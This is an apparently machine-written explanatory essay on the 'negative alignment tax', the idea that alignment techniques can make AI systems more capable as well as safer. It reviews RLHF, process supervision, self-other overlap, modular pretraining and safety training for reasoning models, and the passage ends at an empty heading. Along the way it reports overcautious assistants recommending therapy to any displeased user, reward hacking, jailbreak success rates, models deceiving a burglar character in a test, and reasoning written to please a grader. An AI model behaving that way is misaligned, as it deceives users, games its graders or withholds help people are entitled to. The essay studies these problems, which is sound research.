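# Negative alignment tax: can alignment techniques make AI systems more capable as well as safer?

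## What is an alignment tax, and when is it negative?

An alignment tax is the extra resources an aligned AI system requires, or the performance it gives up, compared with an unaligned alternative. A system is aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what the people operating it want. The tax can take the form of researchers' time, computing power, months of delay, or worse results on the tasks customers buy the system for. It is negative when the aligned system is more capable than the alternative or requires fewer resources.

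The idea matters mostly because AI companies compete. If alignment makes a product worse or more expensive, a company has a reason to skip it, and a stronger reason once its rivals have skipped it. A negative tax would reverse that incentive, because even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt the technique for profit. AE Studio, a software consultancy with an alignment research team, has argued since 2024 that such techniques exist and that researchers should look for more of them.

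### Christiano's account

The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global San Francisco, an effective altruism conference. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He said it arises if there is some tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its operator wants and having one that is competent.

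Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had already roughly estimated one form of the tax, the extra development time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) imagines two projects building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. Both have the same ideas and hardware, but one is careful and the other takes every possible shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever is less. He compared this to building a rocket, where he said most of the cost goes into preventing an explosion. His reasons came from ordinary engineering: extra components for monitoring, longer tests, slower approval of changes, and shortcuts that the careful team has to refuse.

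Christiano narrowed the idea of what the tax covers. The overview slide in his post about the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence, and coping with AI's effects on the world. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on the post that the tax applies to the alignment branch and not to competence. By alignment Christiano meant intent alignment, meaning that the system is trying to do what its operator wants. A system that misreads a request and carries it out badly can still be aligned in this sense, because its failure is one of competence.

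A negative tax, where improving a system's intent also improves its competence, is a discovery only when the two are separate properties. If "aligned" meant "succeeds in doing what we want", almost any gain in ability would count as a gain in alignment, and negative taxes would be common by definition.

Christiano saw two ways to respond to the tax. One is to pay it, by persuading developers or governments to accept it or by brokering agreements under which competitors accept it together. The other is to reduce it through technical research. *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of the talk, covers two routes for this research. Researchers can advance kinds of algorithm that are easier to align until they compete with the rest, or they can find ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. To illustrate the first route, Christiano contrasted systems whose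 beliefs people can read with opaque systems optimised as black boxes. Someone who thinks the readable kind is easier to align (he took this to be MIRI's view) can reduce the tax by making that kind work better. In later discussions the best case was usually a tax of zero, at which point nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. The tax would become negative if technical research reduced it further.

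### Three kinds of cost

Christiano's definition doesn't specify what to measure. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, distinguished three quantities in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around late 2022. The performance tax is the loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. The development tax is the effort and money spent aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate its answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one.

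Leike's main example was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer. He guessed that InstructGPT had cost between 5 and 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. The first run through the training pipeline took about nine months, but the team later cut this to three by reusing data and code. Both of these taxes were positive. The performance tax was mixed. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the pretraining data into the later training. But on what Leike called usability, the tax was "quite significantly negative". A base model is hard to use because it is trained only to predict text, not to help. On prompts from OpenAI's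 playground, human raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the larger model had worked examples in its prompt.

So one model could have a positive tax on translation, a negative tax on usability and a positive development tax at the same time. Leike also noted that the comparison with GPT-3 left out content restrictions, which might add a performance tax if the model refuses legitimate requests.

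Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in extra computation. If the aligned model needs T percent more computation per answer to match the baseline on some capability, the tax is T percent. Generating two answers every time and keeping the better one doubles the computation, a tax of 100 percent. In his second example, the model generates four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, which takes 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original computation. That is a tax of 30 percent, though he mistakenly wrote 40. The measure is useful because it converts a benchmark score into a computing cost, and Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he conceded that the products differed in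 other ways.

There is less pressure to keep the tax low when AI systems don't have to compete for customers. Leike considered one such case, using AI systems to do alignment research. If that work costs 1 percent of what it takes to develop the next model, a 1,000 percent tax would raise the cost to 11 percent, which a developer could afford. A negative tax is therefore most valuable where an aligned product has to compete with an unaligned one for buyers.

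### Why the sign can go either way

For performance, the usual formula is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

$$\text{tax} = \text{score before alignment} - \text{score after alignment},$$

where both scores come from the same set of general tests. A positive result means that alignment training cost the model some ability, and a negative result means that the model gained some. Nothing in the definition favours either.

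Their analysis of training also shows where the sign comes from. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training works by lowering a loss, a measure of error, and it does so by moving the parameters a small step against the loss's gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the loss on safety data, $g_{\text{cap}}$ the gradient of a loss on general material such as reasoning or coding problems, and $\eta$ the size of the step. A safety step changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}$. To first order, which is to say for a step small enough that curvature can be ignored, the capability loss then changes by

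$$\Delta L_{\text{cap}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{cap}}, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point less than 90 degrees apart, the inner product is positive and the step that improves safety also lowers the capability loss, so the tax on that step is negative. If they point more than 90 degrees apart, the inner product is negative and the capability loss rises. At exactly 90 degrees, the safety step does not change the capability loss.

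To avoid the conflict, Sun and colleagues use a small sample of data to estimate the directions that matter for general ability, then remove any component along them from each safety step, so that the inner product becomes zero. This protects the model from first-order harm but also discards any part of the safety step that would have helped, so the method aims for a tax of zero and gives up the chance of a negative one. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) builds a theory on the same geometry in the space of a model's internal representations. It defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the directions that carry capability. Because a square is never negative, this rate measures how entangled safety and capability are, but not whether the entanglement helps or hurts.

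The gradient condition is only a partial explanation of the tax. It holds for one small step, but training takes many steps, and the gradients change direction along the way. It also concerns the loss on sample data, which is only a proxy for a test score. Each capability has its own gradient, so the same step can improve coding and damage translation. Sun and colleagues themselves list other sources of the tax, including the choice of training data, badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks.

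The sign of the tax also depends on the baseline, the system with which one compares the aligned model, so it can flip without any change in training. In an invented example, a base model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of useful work. A helpful-only model, which developers have trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, scores 80, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 78. The tax is 60 − 78 = −18 against the base model and 80 − 78 = +2 against the helpful-only model. The sign differs because only the first comparison counts the 20 points gained by learning to follow instructions as a benefit of alignment.

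On Christiano's definition they arguably do count, because a model that follows instructions is closer to trying to do what its operator wants than a model that merely continues text. But a competitor who cares nothing for safety can take the 20 points, skip the harmlessness training and keep the last 2 points as well. The helpful-only model is therefore usually the baseline that matters when asking whether the market will reward safety. A study's stated baseline may also differ from the one it uses. Sun and colleagues define their tax relative to a "pre-trained" model, but their experiments start from the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which had already learned to follow instructions, so their comparison is closer to the second sum than to the first.

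Yudkowsky was comparing whole projects, whereas a benchmark compares two versions of one model. A technique could make a model both safer and more capable, which is a negative tax by the formula, even if building a trustworthy AGI still took years longer than building an untrustworthy one.

### From Leike to AE Studio

Researchers had begun to measure alignment taxes and look for ways to avoid them before anyone wrote of a negative one. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues reported that larger language models did not incur significant alignment taxes. In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they wanted to avoid a tax because it encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Leike's post then named the negative case, noting that alignment training sometimes raises scores on several benchmarks, "corresponding to a negative performance tax".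 In February 2023 András Kornai and colleagues used the term "safety dividend" for a proposal under which a more rational system would be both more capable and safer. Later that year OpenAI used the term "negative alignment tax" for process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer.

AE Studio is a software and data science consultancy that has grown without outside investors and spends its profits on research. From 2016 its main cause was brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a machine, which its founders hoped would one day make people capable enough to solve problems like alignment. By December 2023, when it had about 150 staff, the company had concluded that AI was arriving too quickly for that plan and had published an alignment agenda. AE Studio argued that the field had explored only a small part of the possible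 research directions, and it offered ten neglected ones, ranging from training AI on brain signals to lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

The first item in AE Studio's agenda contained the idea of a negative alignment tax, though the agenda did not use the phrase. AE Studio proposed to study how the human brain produces empathy, altruism and other prosocial behaviour, and to build similar mechanisms into AI. One of these was self-other overlap, which later became the company's best-known method. AE Studio wanted to test whether prosocial learning algorithms perform and scale better than the default ones. If they did, developers would have a commercial reason to use them. The agenda mentioned an alignment tax only once, in the ordinary sense, as a worry that provably safe designs might not be competitive.

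In a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the company made the general argument under its present name, defining a negative alignment tax as a case where an AI system's alignment properties make it more capable. It admitted that the idea was speculative and optimistic. Looking for such cases has since become the company's public identity. An outside summary of its programme, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, describes the aim as an empirical search for "negative alignment taxes" and puts the team at about 15 full-time staff.

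One reader of the 2024 post objected that the idea fails in the limit, because an agent will achieve less of its own goal if it must also serve someone else's. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, replied that this was why other people's interests should be part of the agent's own goal from the start. He suspected that such a design could have a negative tax, because many social skills may depend on having that kind of goal.

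## Do AE Studio's main examples hold up?

In its September 2024 post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio argued that certain alignment techniques produce systems that are both more capable and more aligned than their unaligned counterparts. This is a stronger claim than that safety and performance sometimes rise together. Suppose we plot every AI system a developer could build by its performance and alignment. The best available systems form a curve, along which a developer can get more of one property only by giving up some of the other. AE Studio argued that the techniques move this entire curve outwards. Trade-offs would remain on the new curve, as the company acknowledged, so a developer could still take most of the gain as performance.

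A technique supports this claim if it makes a system both safer and more capable than what a developer indifferent to safety would have built. AE Studio's main existing examples were RLHF and process supervision, though it warned that its examples were almost certainly not the best possible ones. It was more excited about algorithms modelled on human empathy and cooperation, but its post gave no results for them.

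### RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the three steps by which RLHF produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, the language model answered fresh prompts while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to maximise

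$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from the first step. The $\beta$ term penalises answers that the first-step model would rarely produce, which keeps the new model from drifting towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly. The $\gamma$ term rewards the model for continuing to predict text from GPT-3's original training data.

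This last term mixes in pretraining data, which recovered most of InstructGPT's early performance losses. With it, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, but still did worse on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and on French-to-English translation.

AE Studio relied on a more favourable result from Anthropic in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that whether the training lowered or raised their ability depended on their size. Models under about 10 billion parameters lost ability on a wide range of tests. Those with 13 and 52 billion did better than the raw language models without worked examples, and about as well with them. RLHF also improved the programming of models that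 Anthropic had already fine-tuned on code, presumably because they became better at following instructions in general. Bai and colleagues noted a possible confound: people had given feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models best.

These models were trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two goals conflicted, which is a problem for AE Studio's argument. For helpfulness, Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained on only one set of data did much worse than chance on the other. Earlier in the project, many of the trained assistants recommended therapy to any user who expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues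 blamed on too much optimisation for harmlessness. The conflict was weaker in larger preference models but still present. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion.

One reader of AE Studio's post based an objection on this distinction. He argued that if a company told its raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, the model would probably become more capable, since users already complain about refusals. The apparent negative tax would then be a capability technique combined with a small positive tax. He proposed what he called System 2 alignment, in which an AI agent thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can use that review to check whether a plan will work, whether it is ethical, or both, and adding the ethical check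 takes slightly longer.

AE Studio replied that some techniques, like the reader's, can serve either alignment or capability depending on how a developer implements them, and agreed that these have no inherent negative tax. It said others improve both "by their very nature". Its best concrete example was RLHF, because every major lab had adopted it, including some that seemed hardly to care about alignment. It also thought the complaint about refusals was overstated, given how much GPT-4 differed from its base model.

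RLHF seems to fit AE Studio's first category better than its second. The algorithm pushes a model towards whatever the raters prefer, and developers can change what that is. Anthropic used the same process to train purely helpful models, and Bai and colleagues found them far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models also trained on harmlessness data. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic again trained the two kinds separately, and the model with harmlessness data was significantly more harmless. InstructGPT had no harmlessness training, and OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training. The model followed instructions better than GPT-3, including harmful ones, and produced far more toxic output when a prompt explicitly asked for it.

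Part of the example holds up. Learning to follow instructions counts as alignment on Christiano's definition, and RLHF also makes the model more useful. Another reader had objected that a lab pays a tax whenever the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere, and AE Studio answered that an alignment technique might itself be the best use of the money. It probably was for InstructGPT. The final training run of the largest version used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger did. But the argument doesn't extend to harmlessness, because Anthropic measured its benchmark gains against raw language models, not against a model trained only to be helpful.

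AE Studio now claims less for RLHF. In its 2024 post, it already called RLHF imperfect and unlikely to scale. On its 2026 website, it groups RLHF with refusal training and output filters as methods that shape behaviour but "don't align the model underneath". If that is right, RLHF shows that competition can spread a technique that began as safety research, but it supports the 2024 claim less than a technique that produces a deeply aligned model would.

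### Process supervision

A language model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and outcome supervision will still reward it. Process supervision removes that incentive by grading each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, compared the two methods on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

In the main experiment, one model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The outcome-supervised reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct. The process-supervised one was trained on about 800,000 human labels, each marking one step as positive, negative or neutral. It scored a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95 percent each would score 0.95¹⁰,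 or about 60 percent.

With process supervision, the system solved 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems. Process supervision beat outcome supervision regardless of how many candidate solutions the system chose from, and the gap widened as the number grew. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent, against 63.8 percent for outcome supervision and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. These comparisons were unfair because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Process supervision also won in a smaller experiment that corrected for this by using identical data, with the large process-supervised model replacing human labellers.

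Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", though they said it was unknown how far this would generalise beyond mathematics. They have good evidence that it improves performance. They also argue, reasonably, that it is safer, because people can follow the reasoning more easily and training rewards a process that people endorse instead of a result that a model might reach by exploiting the grader. But the experiment measured no safety property. It produced a better judge of mathematical work, and the team deliberately left for later the step of training the model that wrote the solutions on that judge's rewards. The experiment therefore didn't show whether a model trained this way would behave more safely.

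The method also had a development cost. A computer can check final answers in MATH, but people had to label the steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 study of ways to enhance a finished model, treats process supervision as a capability enhancement worth roughly 8 percent over outcome supervision. It also notes the significant labour cost of the data.

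AE Studio also cited OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released the same month as the post, as the strongest evidence to date that rewarding each step improves both capability and alignment. It pointed to o1's fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But OpenAI did not say in its public documents on o1 whether it had used process supervision. The improvement was real, but nobody outside the company could attribute it to step-level rewards.

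Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, described the opposite approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded its reasoning model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, and placed no other constraint on the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged outcomes or steps, because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives three further reasons why DeepSeek dropped step-level rewards after an early attempt: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and repeatedly retraining the reward model takes substantial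 resources.

Other researchers ran into similar problems in *Stop Summation* (2025). One method of adding up step-level process rewards led the model to write more and more thinking steps and fewer steps towards a solution. Another method taught it to put everything into a single enormous step, which defeated the purpose of grading step by step. The researchers remedied this by adding rewards for verifiably correct final answers, but training still collapsed after 365 updates when they doubled the weight of the process rewards.

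None of this proves that process supervision is a dead end. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, takes R1's success as proof that step-level reward models are easier to hack than outcome-based ones, but R1's success doesn't show this, because DeepSeek rejected both in favour of fixed rules. Another survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes several groups still developing step-level rewards, some without explicit step labels. But R1 does undermine the commercial argument. A technique spreads through competition only if rivals can't get the same capability more cheaply without it, and DeepSeek got a large gain by checking answers.

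R1 also shows why safety needed to be measured as well as capability. It reasons better than V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built on the same base model, but is less resistant to misuse. Without the company's external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 percent of the questions in DeepSeek's own safety test, compared with 17.6 percent for V3. Under jailbreak attacks, the figures were 85.9 and 36.4 percent. This comparison can't show that grading the reasoning steps would have helped, because the two models differ in more than their rewards and DeepSeek didn't train a process-supervised version of R1. DeepSeek did measure a tax on readable reasoning, one of the benefits claimed for process supervision. R1's predecessor had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a reward for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

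A model punished for what it admits in its reasoning can escape the penalty by leaving the admission out, but to earn a reward for a correct step, it has to write something that a grader can check against the problem. Both methods train the model on its visible reasoning, though, and a model under enough pressure to please the grader might also learn to write steps that have little to do with how it reached the answer.

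### Ten more papers, and a test for safetywashing

In February 2025 AE Studio published a longer list. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* summarises ten recent papers as examples of alignment giving a competitive advantage. Going by the company's own summaries, half of them report only accuracy or the quality of answers:

- *Shepherd*, a small model that criticises other models' answers
- a method in which a model checks its own chain of reasoning
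- a method that trains models to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating correct ones
- *Step-KTO*, which gives feedback on each step of a mathematical solution
- *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, which has a model generate and recombine candidate plans

These techniques may well be useful, and some could help people oversee AI systems. But a higher score in mathematics or planning is evidence of greater capability, not safety, even if the method is called alignment-inspired.

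Two papers are borderline examples. *RAG-Reward* reports fewer hallucinations when a model answers from retrieved documents, which is a safety improvement only if factual accuracy counts as safety. *Feature Guided Activation Additions* gives developers more precise control over a model's output by adding signals to its internal activations. That control could improve safety, but developers can use it to steer a model towards any behaviour, safe or unsafe.

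The remaining three papers measured alignment in some form, but none clearly shows a negative tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reduces a positive tax by averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF to get the best balance between new alignment and old abilities. The paper on multi-objective RLHF produces a range of models that balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. It does better on all three than other methods, but those are also alignment methods, and its own models are Pareto-optimal, meaning that none can improve on one goal without losing on another. *Aligner* is the strongest candidate. It adds a small model that corrects a larger model's answers, and it improved helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty together. But running a second model takes extra computation, which is itself a tax on Leike's measure, so the overall tax is negative only if the better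 answers are worth more than the extra computation.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, offer a more systematic way to judge such results. They use the word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety, a danger AE Studio had itself acknowledged. Their test asks whether a safety benchmark measures anything that general ability does not. They put the scores of many models on standard capability tests into a table $B$, with one row per model, and find the single direction $v$ along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is its entry in

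$$c = Bv.$$

They then compute the rank correlation between $c$ and the models' scores on the safety benchmark. A high correlation means the benchmark ranks the models in nearly the same order as a general test of ability would.

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined had this problem. Among 26 chat models, the correlation with capability was 81.2 percent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, which scores how well answers match human preferences. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated negatively with capability, at between −28 and −43 percent. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back the answer a user prefers, was worse in more capable models. They also complained that researchers increasingly used "scalable oversight", a term for supervising AI systems that surpass their supervisors,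 to mean process-based feedback and better mathematics scores.

By this standard, the five papers that report only accuracy or answer quality have no distinct safety result to test. The factual gains in *RAG-Reward* and the TruthfulQA improvements from InstructGPT and Anthropic are doubtful evidence of safety, because truthfulness scores track ability so closely. The harmlessness results in *Aligner* and the multi-objective paper are harder to dismiss, since a stronger model isn't automatically more resistant to misuse. Anthropic also made its models harder to provoke, which is better evidence of safety than its benchmark gains, but that improvement came from the harmlessness data, which had no demonstrated benefit to capability.

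The test has limits. It compares different models, whereas a paper like *Aligner* compares the same model with and without a technique, and an improvement in that comparison can be real even on a benchmark that generally tracks ability. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant helps, but they doubt that researchers will do so consistently. A high correlation can also be a sign of success. If every developer adopted a technique that made larger models safer, safety and capability would rise together across the industry, and Ren and colleagues say that researchers should partly judge safety techniques by whether they tie safety to scale in this way. To distinguish that case from safetywashing, a study would have to show that the aligned model was safer than an equally capable one built without the technique.

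## What have measurements since 2023 shown?

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio based its preferred techniques on the idea that human brains run "prosocial algorithms" such as empathy and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. An AI agent with similar algorithms would include people's interests in its own goals, so by default it wouldn't want to harm them. AE Studio also expected such an agent to be more capable, because people prefer working with a system they can trust. Predicting how a decision will affect others is also a useful skill.

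### Self-other overlap

The company has published results for one such mechanism, self-other overlap (SOO). The idea comes from neuroscience. When people think about themselves and about others, their brain activity partly overlaps, and studies have found more overlap in extreme altruists and less in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to increase the equivalent overlap in language models. They hoped a model would be less likely to deceive if it processed advice to someone else the way it processes advice to itself.

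They fine-tuned the models on pairs of prompts. In one prompt the model has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The method runs both prompts and compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at one chosen layer. The loss is the mean squared error between them:

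$$L_{\text{SOO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2,$$

where $a_i^{\text{self}}$ and $a_i^{\text{other}}$ are the $i$-th activations on the two prompts. The loss contains no term for honesty and none to protect the model's abilities. The method is also cheap: fine-tuning three models five times each took about 65 minutes on one GPU.

To test for deception, the researchers gave each model a scenario in which it was in a house with Bob, a burglar, and both wanted to steal an expensive object. That object was in one room and a cheap one was in another, and only the model knew which was where. Bob asked where the expensive object was, and the researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model pointed him to the cheap object's room. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, which gives a score out of ten.

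| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 ± 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 ± 0.15 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 ± 0.23 |

Deception fell sharply in all three models, whereas asking them to be honest had almost no effect. But the two larger models' MT-Bench scores fell by about 5 percent, a small positive tax. Mistral's score rose by 0.04, which is less than the variation between training runs, so its tax was about zero.

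These results don't support the hypothesis that empathy-like mechanisms make a model more capable, though they hardly test it. MT-Bench barely measures social skill. In a more relevant test, each model had to say where Bob believed an object was, after Bob and the model had seen it in different places. All three models scored 100 percent before fine-tuning, so they couldn't improve, and CalmeRys fell to 95.2 percent afterward.

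The honesty result is also narrow, because the training prompts closely resemble the test. In two less similar scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, the larger models deceived less than 7 percent of the time. Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7 percent of the time in the treasure hunt and 59.2 percent in the escape room. The models may also have improved because they learned to name the room with the valuable object whoever is asking, since a model advising itself would name that room. The burglar test can't distinguish that habit from honesty.

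An earlier abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* also gave Mistral's initial deception rate as 95.2 percent instead of 73.6 percent. Nobody outside AE Studio appears to have published a replication.

### GRAM

AE Studio's other main result concerns dangerous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. With GRAM, a developer could give a vetted laboratory a model with advanced virology knowledge and everyone else the same model without it.

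Before training, GRAM gives each sensitive subject, such as virology, its own module, made of a small group of extra neurons in every layer. On virology text, the model predicts the next word using both its general weights and the virology module, but training updates the module more often than the general weights and sometimes freezes the general weights altogether. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the module. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it. To remove the knowledge later, the developer deletes the module.

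Roland and colleagues first tried this on a model with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories about 48 topics. They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. A third experiment covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The models performed about as well in general as an ordinary model trained on all the data. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as well as never training on that subject, and the removal held up well when the researchers fine-tuned the model to recover the knowledge.

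Without GRAM, a developer who wanted five versions of a model, each with different knowledge, would have to filter the data five ways and train five models. GRAM produced all five in one training run, with a fifth of the computation. LoRA, which here means training small add-ons for a model that has never seen the dangerous data, reduced computation by a similar amount. GRAM performed better than LoRA when several modules had to work together, and when half the training data had no subject labels.

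GRAM has a clearly negative tax compared with training five filtered models. But a company that didn't care about safety would train one model on all the data, and GRAM offers no gain in general ability and no saving in computation over that model. GRAM might still make money by letting a company sell trusted customers a capability that it would otherwise withhold from everyone, but nobody has shown this yet. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models, and the researchers still have to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

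### Safety training after reasoning training

The clearest evidence of a positive tax comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples. They compared DirectRefusal examples, which pair each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, with SafeChain examples, which include long reasoning.

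| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but reduced its accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. Part of the loss probably came from teaching a reasoning model to think briefly. SafeChain reduced accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of harmful questions. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

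The choice of baseline matters here too. After SafeChain training, s1.1 was still almost 16 points more accurate than the original model, which had no reasoning training. That gain came from the reasoning training, and the SafeChain version was less safe than the original, but someone using the original as the baseline could report a negative tax.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as something that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. Two datasets and one basic training method are too little evidence that the tax is inevitable. Other researchers have since tried to reduce it, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several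 of their methods, such as freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes from the evidence that safety and usefulness should be measured together, without assuming that one must reduce the other.

*SAVeR²* (2026), which describes a safety-training method for reasoning models, defines a tax that counts only drops in reasoning performance. A rise gives a tax of zero, so the tax can never be negative, like Young's tax rate.

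AI agents can now search for alignment methods that reduce capabilities less. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, and tried them on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An automatic check rejected any method that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved behaviour on a safety test that the agents had not seen.

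Chen and colleagues describe the methods as largely preserving general capability. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven. But the detailed results suggest a tax on instruction-following. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within its margin of error, and the test could detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ten drops are stronger evidence together, because if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand tries. Those odds somewhat overstate the evidence, since several methods started from the same model and all were tested on the same 200 prompts.

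The project provides stronger evidence for a lower development tax. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising alignment data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. Alignment still takes work under this approach, but humans do much less of it.

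### Alignment data in pretraining

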